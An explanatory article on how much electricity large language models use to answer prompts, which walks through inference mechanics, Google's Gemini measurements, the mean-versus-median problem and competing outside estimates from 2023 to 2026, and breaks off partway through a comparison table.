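# Energy use and environmental cost of large language models, and efforts to reduce them

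## How answering a prompt uses electricity

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. The models run in data centres, which are buildings full of computers, and every answer uses electricity there. Answering prompts also uses water, causes carbon dioxide emissions and requires manufactured hardware. According to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), data centres of all kinds used slightly more than 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025. Electricity use by data centres that specialise in AI grew by half that year.

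The electricity that a single answer adds to the total is harder to estimate. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, all at Microsoft, 2025) reports that public estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Much of the difference comes from which machines people count and how busy they assume those machines are. Tracing one prompt from the chip that handles it to the electricity meter makes both easier to understand.

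### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts, and energy is the total it uses over time. A one-watt device running for an hour uses one watt-hour (Wh), which equals 3,600 joules because a watt is one joule per second. A chip that draws 300 watts uses a watt-hour every 12 seconds. A machine can draw a lot of power but use little energy if it runs only briefly.

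According to the IEA, a single advanced server rack, a cabinet of computers the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households by 2027. Yet the IEA also finds that a simple text query now typically uses less electricity than a television does over the same time. A query uses so little because each machine in a data centre serves many people at once, so one person's share of the power is small.

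### Reading the prompt, then writing the answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet. Software first cuts the question into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each roughly a word or part of one. Chat services usually add standing instructions and the earlier conversation to what the person typed. For ordinary chat, Oviedo and colleagues assume 500 input tokens and a median of 300 output tokens.

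The model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. Training sets them by running the program over enormous amounts of text and adjusting the numbers until its predictions improve. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce answers, and answering the wine question involves only inference. The arithmetic runs on an accelerator, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs thousands of calculations at once. Fast memory next to the chip holds the parameters.

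Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the whole input at once. A mechanism called attention compares the tokens with one another, which lets the model link "it" to the right noun several sentences back. Because all 500 tokens are available from the start, the chip can process them in parallel and keep nearly all its circuits busy.

During decoding, the next stage, the model writes the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so a 300-token answer takes about 300 separate passes through the model. On every pass, the chip fetches the parameters from memory again but does only a small amount of arithmetic for the one new token, so it spends most of the time waiting for data. Engineers describe prefill as compute-bound and decoding as memory-bound.

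In *The Cost of Context*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) measured the difference in energy use between reading and writing tokens. They ran two small open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on an Nvidia A100 chip and sampled its power draw every millisecond. They measured reading by stopping the model after one output token, and writing by having it produce 128 tokens and subtracting the energy used for reading. With well-optimised software, an output token took about 850 times as much energy as an input token when the prompt was 1,000 tokens long, and about 750 times as much at 112,000 tokens. With less optimised software the ratio fell to between 150 and 230, but only because reading took about nine times as much energy.

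Ruf and Detyniecki handled one request at a time, which probably inflates these ratios, because a commercial service spreads the fetching of parameters over many requests. But even at 150 to 1, writing 300 tokens for the wine question takes 90 times the energy of reading 500. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) also reports that total energy rose in an almost perfectly straight line with the number of output tokens, and that prefill added a negligible amount. In tests on a Xiaomi phone, *MNN-AECS* (2025) put the energy of decoding at 16 to 26 times that of prefill.

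Reading a long input can take a substantial share of the energy used to answer a prompt. Ruf and Detyniecki call input tokens "effectively negligible" even beyond 100,000 of them, which is right for each token but not for the total. By their ratio, reading 112,000 tokens takes as much energy as writing about 150, which would be a third of the total energy for a 300-token answer. Writing uses most of the energy in ordinary chat, but its share falls when software feeds a model whole documents or code repositories and gets a few lines back.

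Decoding would use far more electricity without the key-value cache. During prefill, the model computes intermediate results for each token, which it will need when comparing later tokens with earlier ones. The software keeps these results in a cache in the chip's memory and adds to them as the answer grows. Without the cache, the model would have to process the entire text again for each new token. A 500-token prompt with a 300-token answer would then take about 195,000 token-computations, compared with 799 with the cache.

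The drawback of caching is that it uses memory. Each open request needs its own cache, which grows with the conversation, so a chip's memory limits how many people it can serve at once.

### Why a half-idle chip wastes electricity

Processing many requests together is the main way to reduce the energy decoding uses per token. The number of requests a processor handles at once is the batch size. With a batch size of 64, the chip fetches the parameters once per step and uses them to generate 64 tokens, one for each request. Modern serving software also uses continuous batching, in which a waiting request immediately replaces a finished one while the rest of the batch continues.

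Utilisation is the share of a chip's capacity that is doing useful work. It matters for energy because, as Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, a chip's power has two parts. The chip draws static power whenever it is on. Dynamic power varies with the amount of calculation and memory traffic.

Take a chip with 100 watts of static power and, at full tilt, another 400 watts of dynamic power (round numbers, for illustration). A job that needs one hour at full utilisation uses 500 Wh. At half utilisation the same job takes two hours. The chip now draws 100 watts of static and 200 watts of dynamic power, which comes to 600 Wh. The calculation itself used 400 Wh both times, while the static part doubled from 100 to 200. In general:

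energy for the job = dynamic energy + (static power × time at full speed) ÷ utilisation

At 10 per cent utilisation the job would use 1,400 Wh, nearly three times the minimum.

Low demand is only one cause of low utilisation. Chung and colleagues found chips idling because the server's ordinary processor could not prepare images and video fast enough. When several accelerators share one model, the faster ones can also be left waiting for the slowest, still drawing static power. Limited memory can reduce utilisation too. One accelerator in their tests could hold 512 simultaneous requests for ordinary conversation with a mid-sized model, but only 128 when the same model answered hard science questions, because the long answers filled the memory with cached results. With the larger DeepSeek R1 model, the chips still had spare computing capacity at the largest batch that fitted in memory.

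Processing prompts in larger batches is more efficient, but users notice the wait while a batch forms, and the time between tokens grows with batch size. Companies that promise fast replies therefore give up some efficiency, and the amount varies greatly with the model and hardware.

### From the chip to the electricity meter

The accelerator sits inside a server with ordinary processors, more memory, network cards and fans. Niu, Zhang and colleagues, in *TokenPowerBench*, measured the power of these components separately during inference. The accelerators typically used over 60 per cent of the energy and the fans a few per cent. Oviedo and colleagues give 10.2 kilowatts as the maximum power draw of a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and assume that a busy one averages about 70 per cent of that.

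Many servers are not busy because demand falls at night, but the operator needs enough machines for the afternoon peak and some spares in case of breakdowns. *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) cites a study by Luccioni and colleagues, who followed one deployed model for about 18 days and found that it kept using energy even when demand was minimal. To estimate a whole fleet's energy use from that of its busy servers, Oviedo and colleagues multiply by 1.31, which accounts for uneven demand, spare machines and networking.

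Data centres also use electricity for cooling and power conversion. Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, and the chillers, pumps and fans that remove the heat need electricity too. More is lost in converting the grid's high-voltage supply to the low voltages that chips need. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity entering the data centre divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. The IEA puts the best large facilities at about 1.1 to 1.2 and older or company-run sites at 1.5 to 1.7. Going from 1.6 to 1.2 removes two-thirds of the overhead and a quarter of the total. Few sites can make that improvement after construction, because the cooling design and the local climate largely determine the PUE.

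A data centre can have a good PUE and still waste electricity, because all power that reaches the computers counts as useful in the ratio, including power drawn by idle servers.

These overheads multiply. If the accelerators use 60 per cent of a server's energy, the server needs about 1.7 kWh for every kilowatt-hour (1,000 Wh) that reaches them. The allowance for spare machines and networking raises this to 2.2 kWh, and a PUE of 1.2 raises it to 2.6 kWh at the data centre's meter. The factors come from different machines and researchers, so 2.6 is only a rough guide. Still, a figure that covers only the chips can easily leave out half of the electricity or more.

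### Training and inference

For years the debate about AI and energy was mostly about training. A 2019 estimate, which *Modest, artistic, and radical solutions to the environmental impact* (2026) repeats, was that training a single model emitted as much carbon as five cars do over their lifetimes. Later models needed far more electricity. *UN Scientists*, a summary from UNRIC, the United Nations' information centre for western Europe, gives estimates of 1.3 gigawatt-hours (1.3 billion Wh) for training OpenAI's GPT-3 and 50 to 70 gigawatt-hours for GPT-4. It puts the electricity use of all the world's data centres in 2025 at 448,000 gigawatt-hours, so even the higher GPT-4 estimate is less than 0.02% of that total.

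A developer trains a given model once, but inference happens every time someone uses it, so attention moved to inference as use grew. The IEA states that the balance of AI's energy consumption has "already shifted decisively from training to inference", but gives no percentage.

Estimates of inference's share of AI's energy use differ widely. Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026), in the United Nations University report *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, put it at 80 to 90 per cent, according to WaterWorld's *UN study raises alarm over AI’s growing water and energy footprint*. Niu and colleagues give more than 90 per cent, but their source is a 2019 Amazon Web Services report, which predates ChatGPT by three years and cannot describe current use. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centres and the power grid, describes inference as "a minority of AI compute energy" but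 predicts that it will overtake training.

The best recent evidence covers individual companies and measures computing capacity or money, not electricity. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development, which includes training. In 2024 research and development had the larger share. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, or about 40 per cent of the total, but it calls these figures "somewhat speculative".

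Part of the disagreement may be about what "training" means. Developers run many experiments before the final run that produces a finished model. Epoch AI found that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing budget in 2024. If that proportion held in 2025, inference made up about half of OpenAI's computing when all the experiments count as training, and about 91 per cent when only the final runs do.

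The wider definition is fairer for estimating AI's electricity use, because the failed experiments used power too. On that definition, an inference share of 40 to 50 per cent at these two developers in 2025 is better supported than 90 per cent. The worldwide share is probably higher, since many companies run models that somebody else trained. Nobody can yet convert these shares of computing into shares of electricity with much confidence. Of the five leading developers that Epoch tracks, only OpenAI has disclosed over time how much electrical power its computing capacity represents, and a chip's actual consumption depends on how heavily it is used.

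## What gets counted in the energy of a query

Google has published two figures for the energy its Gemini assistant used per text prompt in May 2025, 0.10 Wh and 0.24 Wh, both based on power readings from its own machines. The lower figure covers only the accelerators in the company's most efficient data centres. The higher one covers whole servers, idle machines and cooling across all its data centres. Researchers call the equipment and activities included in a figure its measurement boundary.

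Before 2025, most measurements came from researchers running open models on a few machines of their own. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, compared four such efforts. All four metered the accelerators, one also metered the server's processor and memory, and none metered idle machines or cooling. For Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, two methods gave roughly 1.7 Wh and 0.28 Wh per prompt, a difference of about six times. Differences in what was metered probably explain only part of this gap, since one of the four, the AI Energy Score benchmark, handles a single request at a time, which wastes much of the chip's capacity.

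### How Google measured its prompts

Elsworth and colleagues, who work at Google, first listed every model behind the Gemini assistant, including the supporting models that classify prompts and route them. They traced each model to the machines assigned to it and read the power at those machines' power supplies, with separate readings for the accelerators and for the host (the ordinary processor and its memory). They also recorded how long each machine was assigned to a model and how much of that time it spent idle. For every machine and hour, they then calculated:

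- total energy = average power × time assigned × PUE
- overhead = average power × time assigned × (PUE − 1)
- idle energy = idle power × idle time
- active energy = total energy − overhead − idle energy

They split the active energy between the accelerators and the host in proportion to the power each drew. They then totaled each kind of energy over a day or longer and divided each total by the number of prompts people sent in that period.

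The numbers in this example are invented, and chosen to come out near Google's result. A machine serves one model for 24 hours and draws 2,000 watts on average, of which the accelerators draw 1,400. For four of those hours it sits idle at 1,200 watts. The machine uses 48 kWh, and a PUE of 1.1 adds 4.8 kWh of overhead, for a total of 52.8 kWh. Subtracting the overhead and the 4.8 kWh used while idle leaves 43.2 kWh of active energy. The accelerators account for 70 per cent of that, about 30 kWh. If the machine processes 220,000 prompts that day, the full 52.8 kWh comes to 0.24 Wh per prompt.

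Google's actual figures for May 2025 were:

| Part of the energy | All data centres (Wh per prompt) | Most efficient tenth (Wh per prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Processor and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| All four | 0.24 | 0.17 |

A television that draws 100 watts uses 0.24 Wh in just under nine seconds.

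The 0.10 Wh figure covers only accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres, where chips are busier. Elsworth and colleagues calculated it to imitate earlier benchmarks, which usually run on a fully loaded machine. Counting only accelerators reduces the 0.24 Wh figure to 0.14 Wh across all data centres, and counting only the most efficient sites reduces it further to 0.10 Wh. In *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, a blog post about the paper, Vahdat and Dean (2025) call the 0.10 Wh figure "an optimistic scenario at best".

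Google's total is about 1.7 times the energy of its accelerators, compared with 2.6 times in the previous section's rough estimate. Google's overhead was lower at each step. Accelerators used 70 per cent of a working server's energy, rather than the 60 per cent assumed in the estimate. Idle machines added about a tenth, while the estimate allowed 31 per cent for spare machines and networking. Google's average PUE was 1.09, rather than 1.2.

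### A median made from averages

Elsworth and colleagues calculated the 0.24 Wh median by taking each model's average energy per prompt, ranking the models from lowest to highest, and counting prompts up the ranking to the middle one. The figure is the average for the model that served that prompt, not the median energy of individual prompts.

Suppose an assistant runs three models. A light model answers 60 per cent of prompts at an average of 0.24 Wh, a larger one answers 30 per cent at 1 Wh, and the heaviest answers 10 per cent at 5 Wh. The middle prompt goes to the light model, so the median is 0.24 Wh, while the mean is 0.94 Wh. If the heaviest model's average rose to 50 Wh, the mean would rise to 5.4 Wh and the median would not change.

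A median calculated this way includes the light model's long prompts, because they are part of that model's average, but excludes all the energy used by the heavier models. It can also jump when the middle prompt passes from one model to another, even if neither model has changed. Google's reported 33-fold fall in the median between May 2024 and May 2025 compares whichever model held the middle position in each month.

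Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. These prompts either have very many tokens or go to models that few people use, whose machines are therefore underused. That group changes a lot over time, and the mean would vary with it. According to MIT Technology Review's *In a first, Google has released data*, Dean gave the example of someone feeding dozens of books into Gemini and asking for a detailed synopsis.

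The median is a reasonable measure of the energy a typical prompt uses, but it cannot give the assistant's total electricity use, which is the mean multiplied by the number of prompts.

Garland and Heneghan (2026), of Griffith University in Australia, studied how far apart the two can be in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*. They simulated six kinds of request, from general chat to deep problem solving, on four hypothetical models based on large open ones. For each request they drew the numbers of input and output tokens at random, estimated how long the hardware would need, and multiplied that time by the hardware's power. They then added allowances for the data centre and spare machines.

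The median request in the simulation used 0.297 Wh, close to Google's figure, but the mean was 0.797 Wh. The top 10 per cent of requests used 58 per cent of the electricity, and the top 1 per cent used 23 per cent. General chat averaged 0.26 Wh, while deep problem solving averaged 5.5 Wh.

In a Washington Post article, Dunn and Zhao liken asking a chatbot 100 questions to heating up a burrito. Garland and Heneghan point out that this comparison multiplies a median by 100, which understates the total. For the simulated requests, that method gives 29.7 Wh, while the expected total is 79.7 Wh. The same error affects estimates for institutions. In the simulation, people at a university with 20,000 students send about 17 million messages a year. At the median, those messages would use 5.1 megawatt-hours (millions of Wh), but the simulated total is 17.3 megawatt-hours, partly because software also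 makes calls to the model on its own.

Garland and Heneghan present their mix of tasks as an assumption, not a measurement of what people ask. If people mostly chat, the mean energy per query would be closer to the median, so the ratio of 2.7 may not hold for Google's prompts. The model's estimates of processing speed were within a factor of two of published measurements in 12 of 13 test cases, which is accurate enough to support the general shape of the result but not its exact figures.

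Google could report the mean energy per prompt for each Gemini model, because its method already produces each model's total energy and prompt count.

### What outside researchers objected to

Shaolei Ren, of the University of California, Riverside, and Alex de Vries-Gao, whose 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh per ChatGPT request was widely repeated, criticised the paper when it appeared. According to Calma's article for The Verge, *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, they objected that Google had compared its median with earlier averages. Ren also criticised the company for giving no word or token counts. "They're just hiding the critical information," he told Calma. A later section covers their other complaints, about water and carbon accounting.

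The difference between mean and median accounts for only part of the gap between estimates. The 18-day study of one deployed model by Luccioni and colleagues found an average of 4 Wh per prompt, 17 times Google's median. If Gemini's mean were 2.7 times its median, as in the Griffith simulation, the average would still be about six times Google's. Elsworth and colleagues attribute the difference between Google's figure and earlier ones to direct measurement, more efficient models and better batching, and do not mention the choice of statistic. Batching must explain some of the difference, because Luccioni and colleagues ran their model without it.

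The missing token counts are the more serious problem. Generating the answer uses most of the energy in ordinary chat, and nobody outside Google can tell whether the 0.24 Wh figure covers an answer of fifty words or five hundred. A low figure could therefore mean that Google's models are efficient or only that Gemini's answers are short.

In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Mytton praises the level of detail in Google's study, defends its use of the median, and points out that Google measured the energy use of working servers, while most others had modelled it. But he finds no precise definition of "prompt" and no figures for the heaviest 10 or 1 per cent of prompts. He notes that "Gemini Apps" excludes the AI answers in Google Search and the service through which other companies use Gemini. He is also unsure whether the measurement includes data centres that Google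 rents.

A Google spokesperson told Calma that the company was open to submitting the paper for peer review, but declined to answer her other questions on the record. Vahdat and Dean acknowledge in footnotes that the figures do not represent every Gemini text prompt and that no independent third party has verified them.

### Outside the boundary

Even the larger figure leaves out training, data storage, the networks that carry prompts to Google, and the user's phone or laptop. Elsworth and colleagues exclude these networks and devices because Google does not control them. That is a sensible rule for deciding what a company should be able to improve, but control is unrelated to how much energy they use. A laptop that draws 30 watts uses 0.25 Wh in 30 seconds, so reading the answer can take as much electricity as producing it.

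It is less clear whether to count the networks inside the data centre. Elsworth and colleagues count the links between accelerators in one machine but leave out the wider network, which they judge negligible for a text prompt. Mytton notes that they give no figure for it. According to Garland and Heneghan, Oviedo and colleagues allow about 10 per cent for it, based on the specifications of an Nvidia system. If the same allowance applied to Google, its median would rise by about 0.02 Wh.

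Including training could raise the figure much more. If Google used about half its computing for research and development, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI did in 2025, counting a share of that work toward each prompt would roughly double the average. Vahdat and Dean's description of their figure as "the most complete view of AI's overall footprint" is therefore too strong, because the figure covers only the serving of text prompts, though it measures that thoroughly.

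Google does not appear to have published a newer figure than 0.24 Wh, which describes models it was running more than a year and a half ago. In July 2026 its sustainability page still relied on the comparison between May 2024 and May 2025. Brandt (2026) reports in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that Google's electricity demand rose by 37 per cent in 2025, but gives no energy figure per prompt. The highlights page of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) does not give one either.

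It also reflects the overhead of Google's data centers. Brandt cites an industry survey that found an average PUE of 1.54. With that overhead, the same prompts on the same servers would use about 0.34 Wh each.

### Putting published estimates on one boundary

In October 2026 Abderaouf Bahi, a researcher at Chadli Bendjedid University in Algeria, released a database that sorts published estimates by what they count. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, records 134 estimates from 13 sources, each with its unit of work, meaning the thing the figure is for, such as one answer, one image or one task handed to a coding agent. He also checked each estimate for five parts of the boundary:

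| Part of the boundary | Estimates that count it, out of 132 with an energy value |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | 127 |
| Host (processor, memory and other server parts) | 112 |
| Cooling and other building overhead | 94 |
| Idle machines kept for peaks and breakdowns | 1 |
| Making the hardware | 0 |

Another 17 estimates include part of the idle machines' energy or approximate it, and 11 more approximate the building overhead. Five have no stated boundary.

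Bahi converts the estimates to a common boundary that covers the whole server and the building but leaves out idle machines and manufacturing. He multiplies estimates that cover only accelerators by 1.72, which is Google's full figure divided by the part used by accelerators. If an estimate covers the server but not the building, he multiplies it by 1.13, a mid-range PUE among his sources. He applied the first factor to three estimates and the second to 19, and left the other 110 unchanged.

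The factor of 1.72 is slightly too high for Bahi's purpose, since Google's full figure includes the idle machines that his boundary omits. Without them, it would be nearer 1.6. This has little effect on the results because so few estimates need the factor. Raising it to 2 left his typical value for a short answer unchanged at 0.34 Wh.

Bahi tested the factor on Google's pair of figures. Multiplying 0.10 Wh by 1.72 gives 0.17 Wh, well short of 0.24 Wh, and he attributes the shortfall to the busier machines behind the lower figure. Google's breakdown supports his explanation, because all four parts for the most efficient data centres also add up to 0.17 Wh. The factor corrects for the missing equipment but not for how busy the machines are, so an accelerator-only benchmark on a fully loaded chip will still be too low for a commercial service after the correction.

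TokWatt lists 33 estimates of the energy used for a short chat answer of roughly 250 to 500 tokens, with no extended reasoning. They range from 0.032 Wh to 3.3 Wh, a factor of 100, even after Bahi adjusted them to a common boundary and grouped them under one unit of work. He attributes most of the disagreement among published figures to differences in what people count and what work they measure, but the spread that remains after his adjustments suggests that these differences explain less of it. Leaving out equipment accounts for a factor of about two. Most of the rest comes from which model people ran and what they assumed about it. The lowest estimate is for an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the highest is de Vries-Gao's from 2023, which relied on early guesses about ChatGPT's hardware.

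The estimates differ less when the systems are similar. Five of them describe the standard model behind ChatGPT or Gemini, or a generic large commercial service, and range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh, a factor of 1.8. One is Google's measurement, and another is the 0.34 Wh that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave for an average ChatGPT query. Separate groups calculated the other three from hardware specifications and assumed traffic.

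Their agreement makes a few tenths of a watt-hour a believable figure for a short answer from a mainstream chatbot in 2025. But the agreement is looser than a factor of 1.8 suggests. Google's number is a median and Altman's is an average with no stated boundary, so the five figures do not measure quite the same thing, and some of the closeness may be luck. The range also widens to a factor of four if it includes two more commercial models that Bahi counts as comparable, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

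TokWatt is one person's selection of English-language sources, and only four of the 13 went through academic peer review. A 2025 modelling study by Jegham and colleagues supplies 91 of the 134 rows. Bahi's selection rules limit that study to three of the seven estimates behind his value for a short answer, but it supplies nine of the ten behind his value for a reasoning answer.

Among Bahi's sources, only three AI companies have published per-query figures for their own services. The French developer Mistral AI reported emissions and water use but not energy, and OpenAI did not explain how it calculated its figure.

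## Estimating the energy of commercial models from outside

Most AI companies publish no energy figures, so outsiders estimate energy use from what they can observe, such as how quickly answers arrive or how much energy similar open models use on a test machine. Between 2023 and 2026, the usual estimate for an ordinary answer fell from about 3 Wh to about 0.3 Wh. Models and chips became more efficient in those years, but the estimate fell mostly because estimators assumed shorter answers.

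### Where the 3 Wh figure came from

De Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the journal *Joule*, reached the higher figure by two routes. (He is the Alex de Vries-Gao who later criticised Google's paper.)

One method was to divide a service's estimated daily electricity use by its number of daily requests. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips, and received 195 million requests a day. Running continuously at their maximum power of 6.5 kW each, those servers would use 564 MWh a day, or 2.9 Wh per request. De Vries wrote "at most" 2.9 Wh, presumably because few servers draw their maximum power around the clock.

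The other method applied a ratio of financial costs to energy use. In February 2023, Alphabet's chairman said that an exchange with a language model would probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Multiplying Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search by ten gives 3 Wh per exchange.

So anyone who cites 3 Wh to show that a chatbot uses ten times the energy of a web search may only be repeating the chairman's remark. The claim still spread. According to an NYU web page, the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit research firm, paired it with the 2.9 Wh figure. De Vries had warned against both very optimistic and very pessimistic expectations.

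The search figure was already 14 years old in 2023. Vanderbauwhede's *Emissions from ChatGPT are much higher than from conventional search (updated)* adjusts it for better hardware and cooling and gets about 0.04 Wh. A 0.3 Wh chatbot answer would then use about seven times as much energy as a search, so the old ratio would be roughly right even though both numbers in it were too high. But this estimate assumes that a search still involves the same work as in 2009, which nobody outside Google can check. Google also now puts AI-written answers in its search results, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

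### Counting the calculations

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) re-estimated the energy per answer for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, by counting the arithmetic operations needed to produce an answer and calculating how long a chip takes to perform them.

Generating one token takes about two calculations for every parameter the model uses. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size. Epoch AI's best guess was 200 billion parameters, possibly off by a factor of two, and its estimate used the top of that range, 400 billion. GPT-4o is probably a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model, so Epoch AI counted only a quarter of the parameters, or 100 billion. That makes 200 billion calculations per token, or 100 trillion for a 500-token answer.

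An Nvidia H100 chip can do 989 trillion calculations a second, so at full speed it would finish the job in a tenth of a second. But chips spend much of decoding waiting for memory, so Epoch AI assumed they run at a tenth of their peak speed, which makes the job take one second. Including its share of the server and the building, each chip accounts for up to 1,500 watts. Epoch AI assumed 70 per cent of that, or 1,050 watts, which over one second uses 0.29 Wh.

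The assumption about speed rests partly on prices. Renting an H100 cost about $2 an hour. At full speed, a million tokens from Llama 3.1 405B would need 22 cents' worth of rented time, but companies selling access to the model charged $3.50 on average. Anyone can download the model and sell access to it, so competition should keep profits low. Epoch AI concluded that most of the difference came from unused capacity.

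Epoch AI says its figure is much lower than de Vries's mainly because it assumes shorter answers. De Vries's figure builds on a SemiAnalysis estimate that assumed 4,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens (about 1,500 words) per request, older chips, and a model with 175 billion parameters. De Vries then calculated energy use from the servers' maximum power.

Epoch AI tried to err on the high side, but its inputs are uncertain enough that other reasonable choices give anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh. Its figures for long inputs look less reliable. It estimated that a 100,000-token input uses almost 40 Wh, which by its own numbers is the energy needed to write roughly 70,000 tokens. Ruf and Detyniecki measured small models and found that reading 112,000 tokens used as much energy as writing about 150. Their test overstates the energy used in writing, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.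 Epoch AI noted that better methods could greatly reduce the energy used by long inputs, and that it did not know whether OpenAI used them.

A newer Epoch AI estimate is higher because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot.

### OpenAI's own number

Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query comes from a June 2025 post on his blog, where he compared it to what an oven uses in a little over a second. He did not say which models the figure covered, how long the answers were, whether anyone had measured it, or whether "average" meant the mean or a typical query. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed a figure to compare with estimates but found that many details were missing. Two months later Hugging Face, a company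 that hosts open models, wrote that it still could not accept the figure as stated.

The figure fits the outside estimates, but without those details it cannot tell anyone which of them is closest.

### Timing the answers

In *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) estimated the energy use of 30 models from their response speed, which anyone can measure. They calculated the time for a whole answer from public test data on the delay before each model's first token and the number of tokens per second after that. They then multiplied that time by the power of the hardware they thought the model ran on and by the data centre's PUE.

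One estimate for GPT-4o assumes a server with eight H100-class chips that draws about half of its 10.2 kW maximum and handles eight requests at once. Each request's share is then about 0.65 kW, or 0.73 kW with data-center overhead included (a PUE of 1.12). The estimate for a 300-token answer is 0.42 Wh, which corresponds to a response time of about two seconds.

The assumed batch size of eight is the estimate's weak point, because outsiders can time a reply but can't see how many other requests the server is handling. Jegham and colleagues chose eight as a midpoint between 4 and 16, a range they judged consistent with replies that start within a second. If OpenAI handled 64 requests at once at the same speed and power, the estimate would drop to about 0.05 Wh. Larger batches slow each reply, which limits their size, but Chung and colleagues fitted 512 ordinary conversations on a single chip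 with a mid-sized model.

A model may reply slowly because it runs on an old chip, which raises the energy per answer, or because many users share the chip, which lowers it. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, generated text more slowly than the full model, so Jegham and colleagues concluded that OpenAI ran it on older A100 chips. On that assumption, it used as much energy as GPT-4o for a short answer and 18 per cent more for a long one. Epoch AI concluded that the small model probably used less energy, noting that OpenAI charged less than a tenth as much for it and that a company can serve a model more cheaply by letting it generate text more slowly.

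Jegham and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, uses 3.5 Wh for a short answer, eight times their figure for GPT-4o. Epoch AI, however, expected DeepSeek-V3 to use less energy per token than GPT-4o, because only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time.

Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026), in *This Is Taking Too Long*, tested the timing method on two small Mistral models that can be downloaded or used through Mistral's online service. They ran 100 prompts on six kinds of Nvidia chip, in batches of eight, and recorded the energy used. They then timed the same prompts on Mistral's service. For the larger model, Mistral NeMo, the service took about 7 milliseconds per token, compared with 6 to 7 on the newer chips and 11 to 12 on the older ones. For the smaller model, the service's time fell between those of the newer and older chips.

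The evidence from Krupp and colleagues suggests that response times can hint at the generation of chip, but it doesn't support their broader claim that time per token is a reasonable proxy for energy. They had no energy reading from Mistral, so their estimate holds only if Mistral's machines draw similar power and handle similar batches. Even on their own machines, where they knew the chip, the energy calculated from its rated power was 16 to 43 per cent below the recorded energy.

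### Microsoft's formula

Oviedo and colleagues start from the server instead of the user. Their formula, which *Joule* published in 2026, is:

energy per answer (Wh) = PUE ÷ 3.6 × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ tokens per second

The tokens per second are the server's total output across all users, not the speed one user sees. Dividing the length of an answer by that rate gives the answer's share of server time in seconds. Multiplying by power in kilowatts gives kilojoules, and dividing by 3.6 converts them to watt-hours. Multiplying by PUE adds the building's overhead.

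A server with eight H100 chips draws 7.1 kW at 70 per cent of its maximum power. If it writes 2,300 tokens a second, a rate chosen for illustration, in a building with a PUE of 1.2, a 300-token answer takes 0.13 seconds and uses 0.31 Wh. At 230 tokens a second and the same power, the answer would use 3.1 Wh. A tenfold error in throughput is therefore enough to produce the whole gap between the old and new estimates. An error in PUE or server power alone could not, since Oviedo and colleagues expect PUE to lie between about 1.05 and 1.4 and server power between 40 and 90 per cent of the maximum.

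One study took throughput from Nvidia's published benchmarks of five open models on fully loaded servers, then drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and power usage effectiveness (PUE). For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median energy was 0.31 Wh per standard answer, with the middle half of results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. For long answers, with a median of 5,000 output tokens, the median energy was 3.91 Wh, with the middle half between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh.

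The long-answer figure is probably too low. The benchmarks stop at 4,000 output tokens, and Oviedo and colleagues assumed that throughput stays constant beyond that, although real systems often slow down as the cache grows. They also fixed the input at 500 tokens, so the medians do not apply to queries that include a long report.

The standard figure leaves out spare machines and is a median, which is lower than the mean. The total for a billion standard queries accounts for both and works out to 0.73 Wh per query.

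### How much of the fall was answer length

Dividing each estimate by the answer length its authors assumed gives a different picture of the fall since 2023:

| Estimate | Model | Output tokens assumed | Wh per answer | Wh per 1,000 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries, 2023 | ChatGPT in early 2023 | 2,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | GPT-4o | 500 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jegham and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 300 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
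| Oviedo and colleagues, 2026 | Large open models | 300 (median) | 0.31 | 1.0 |

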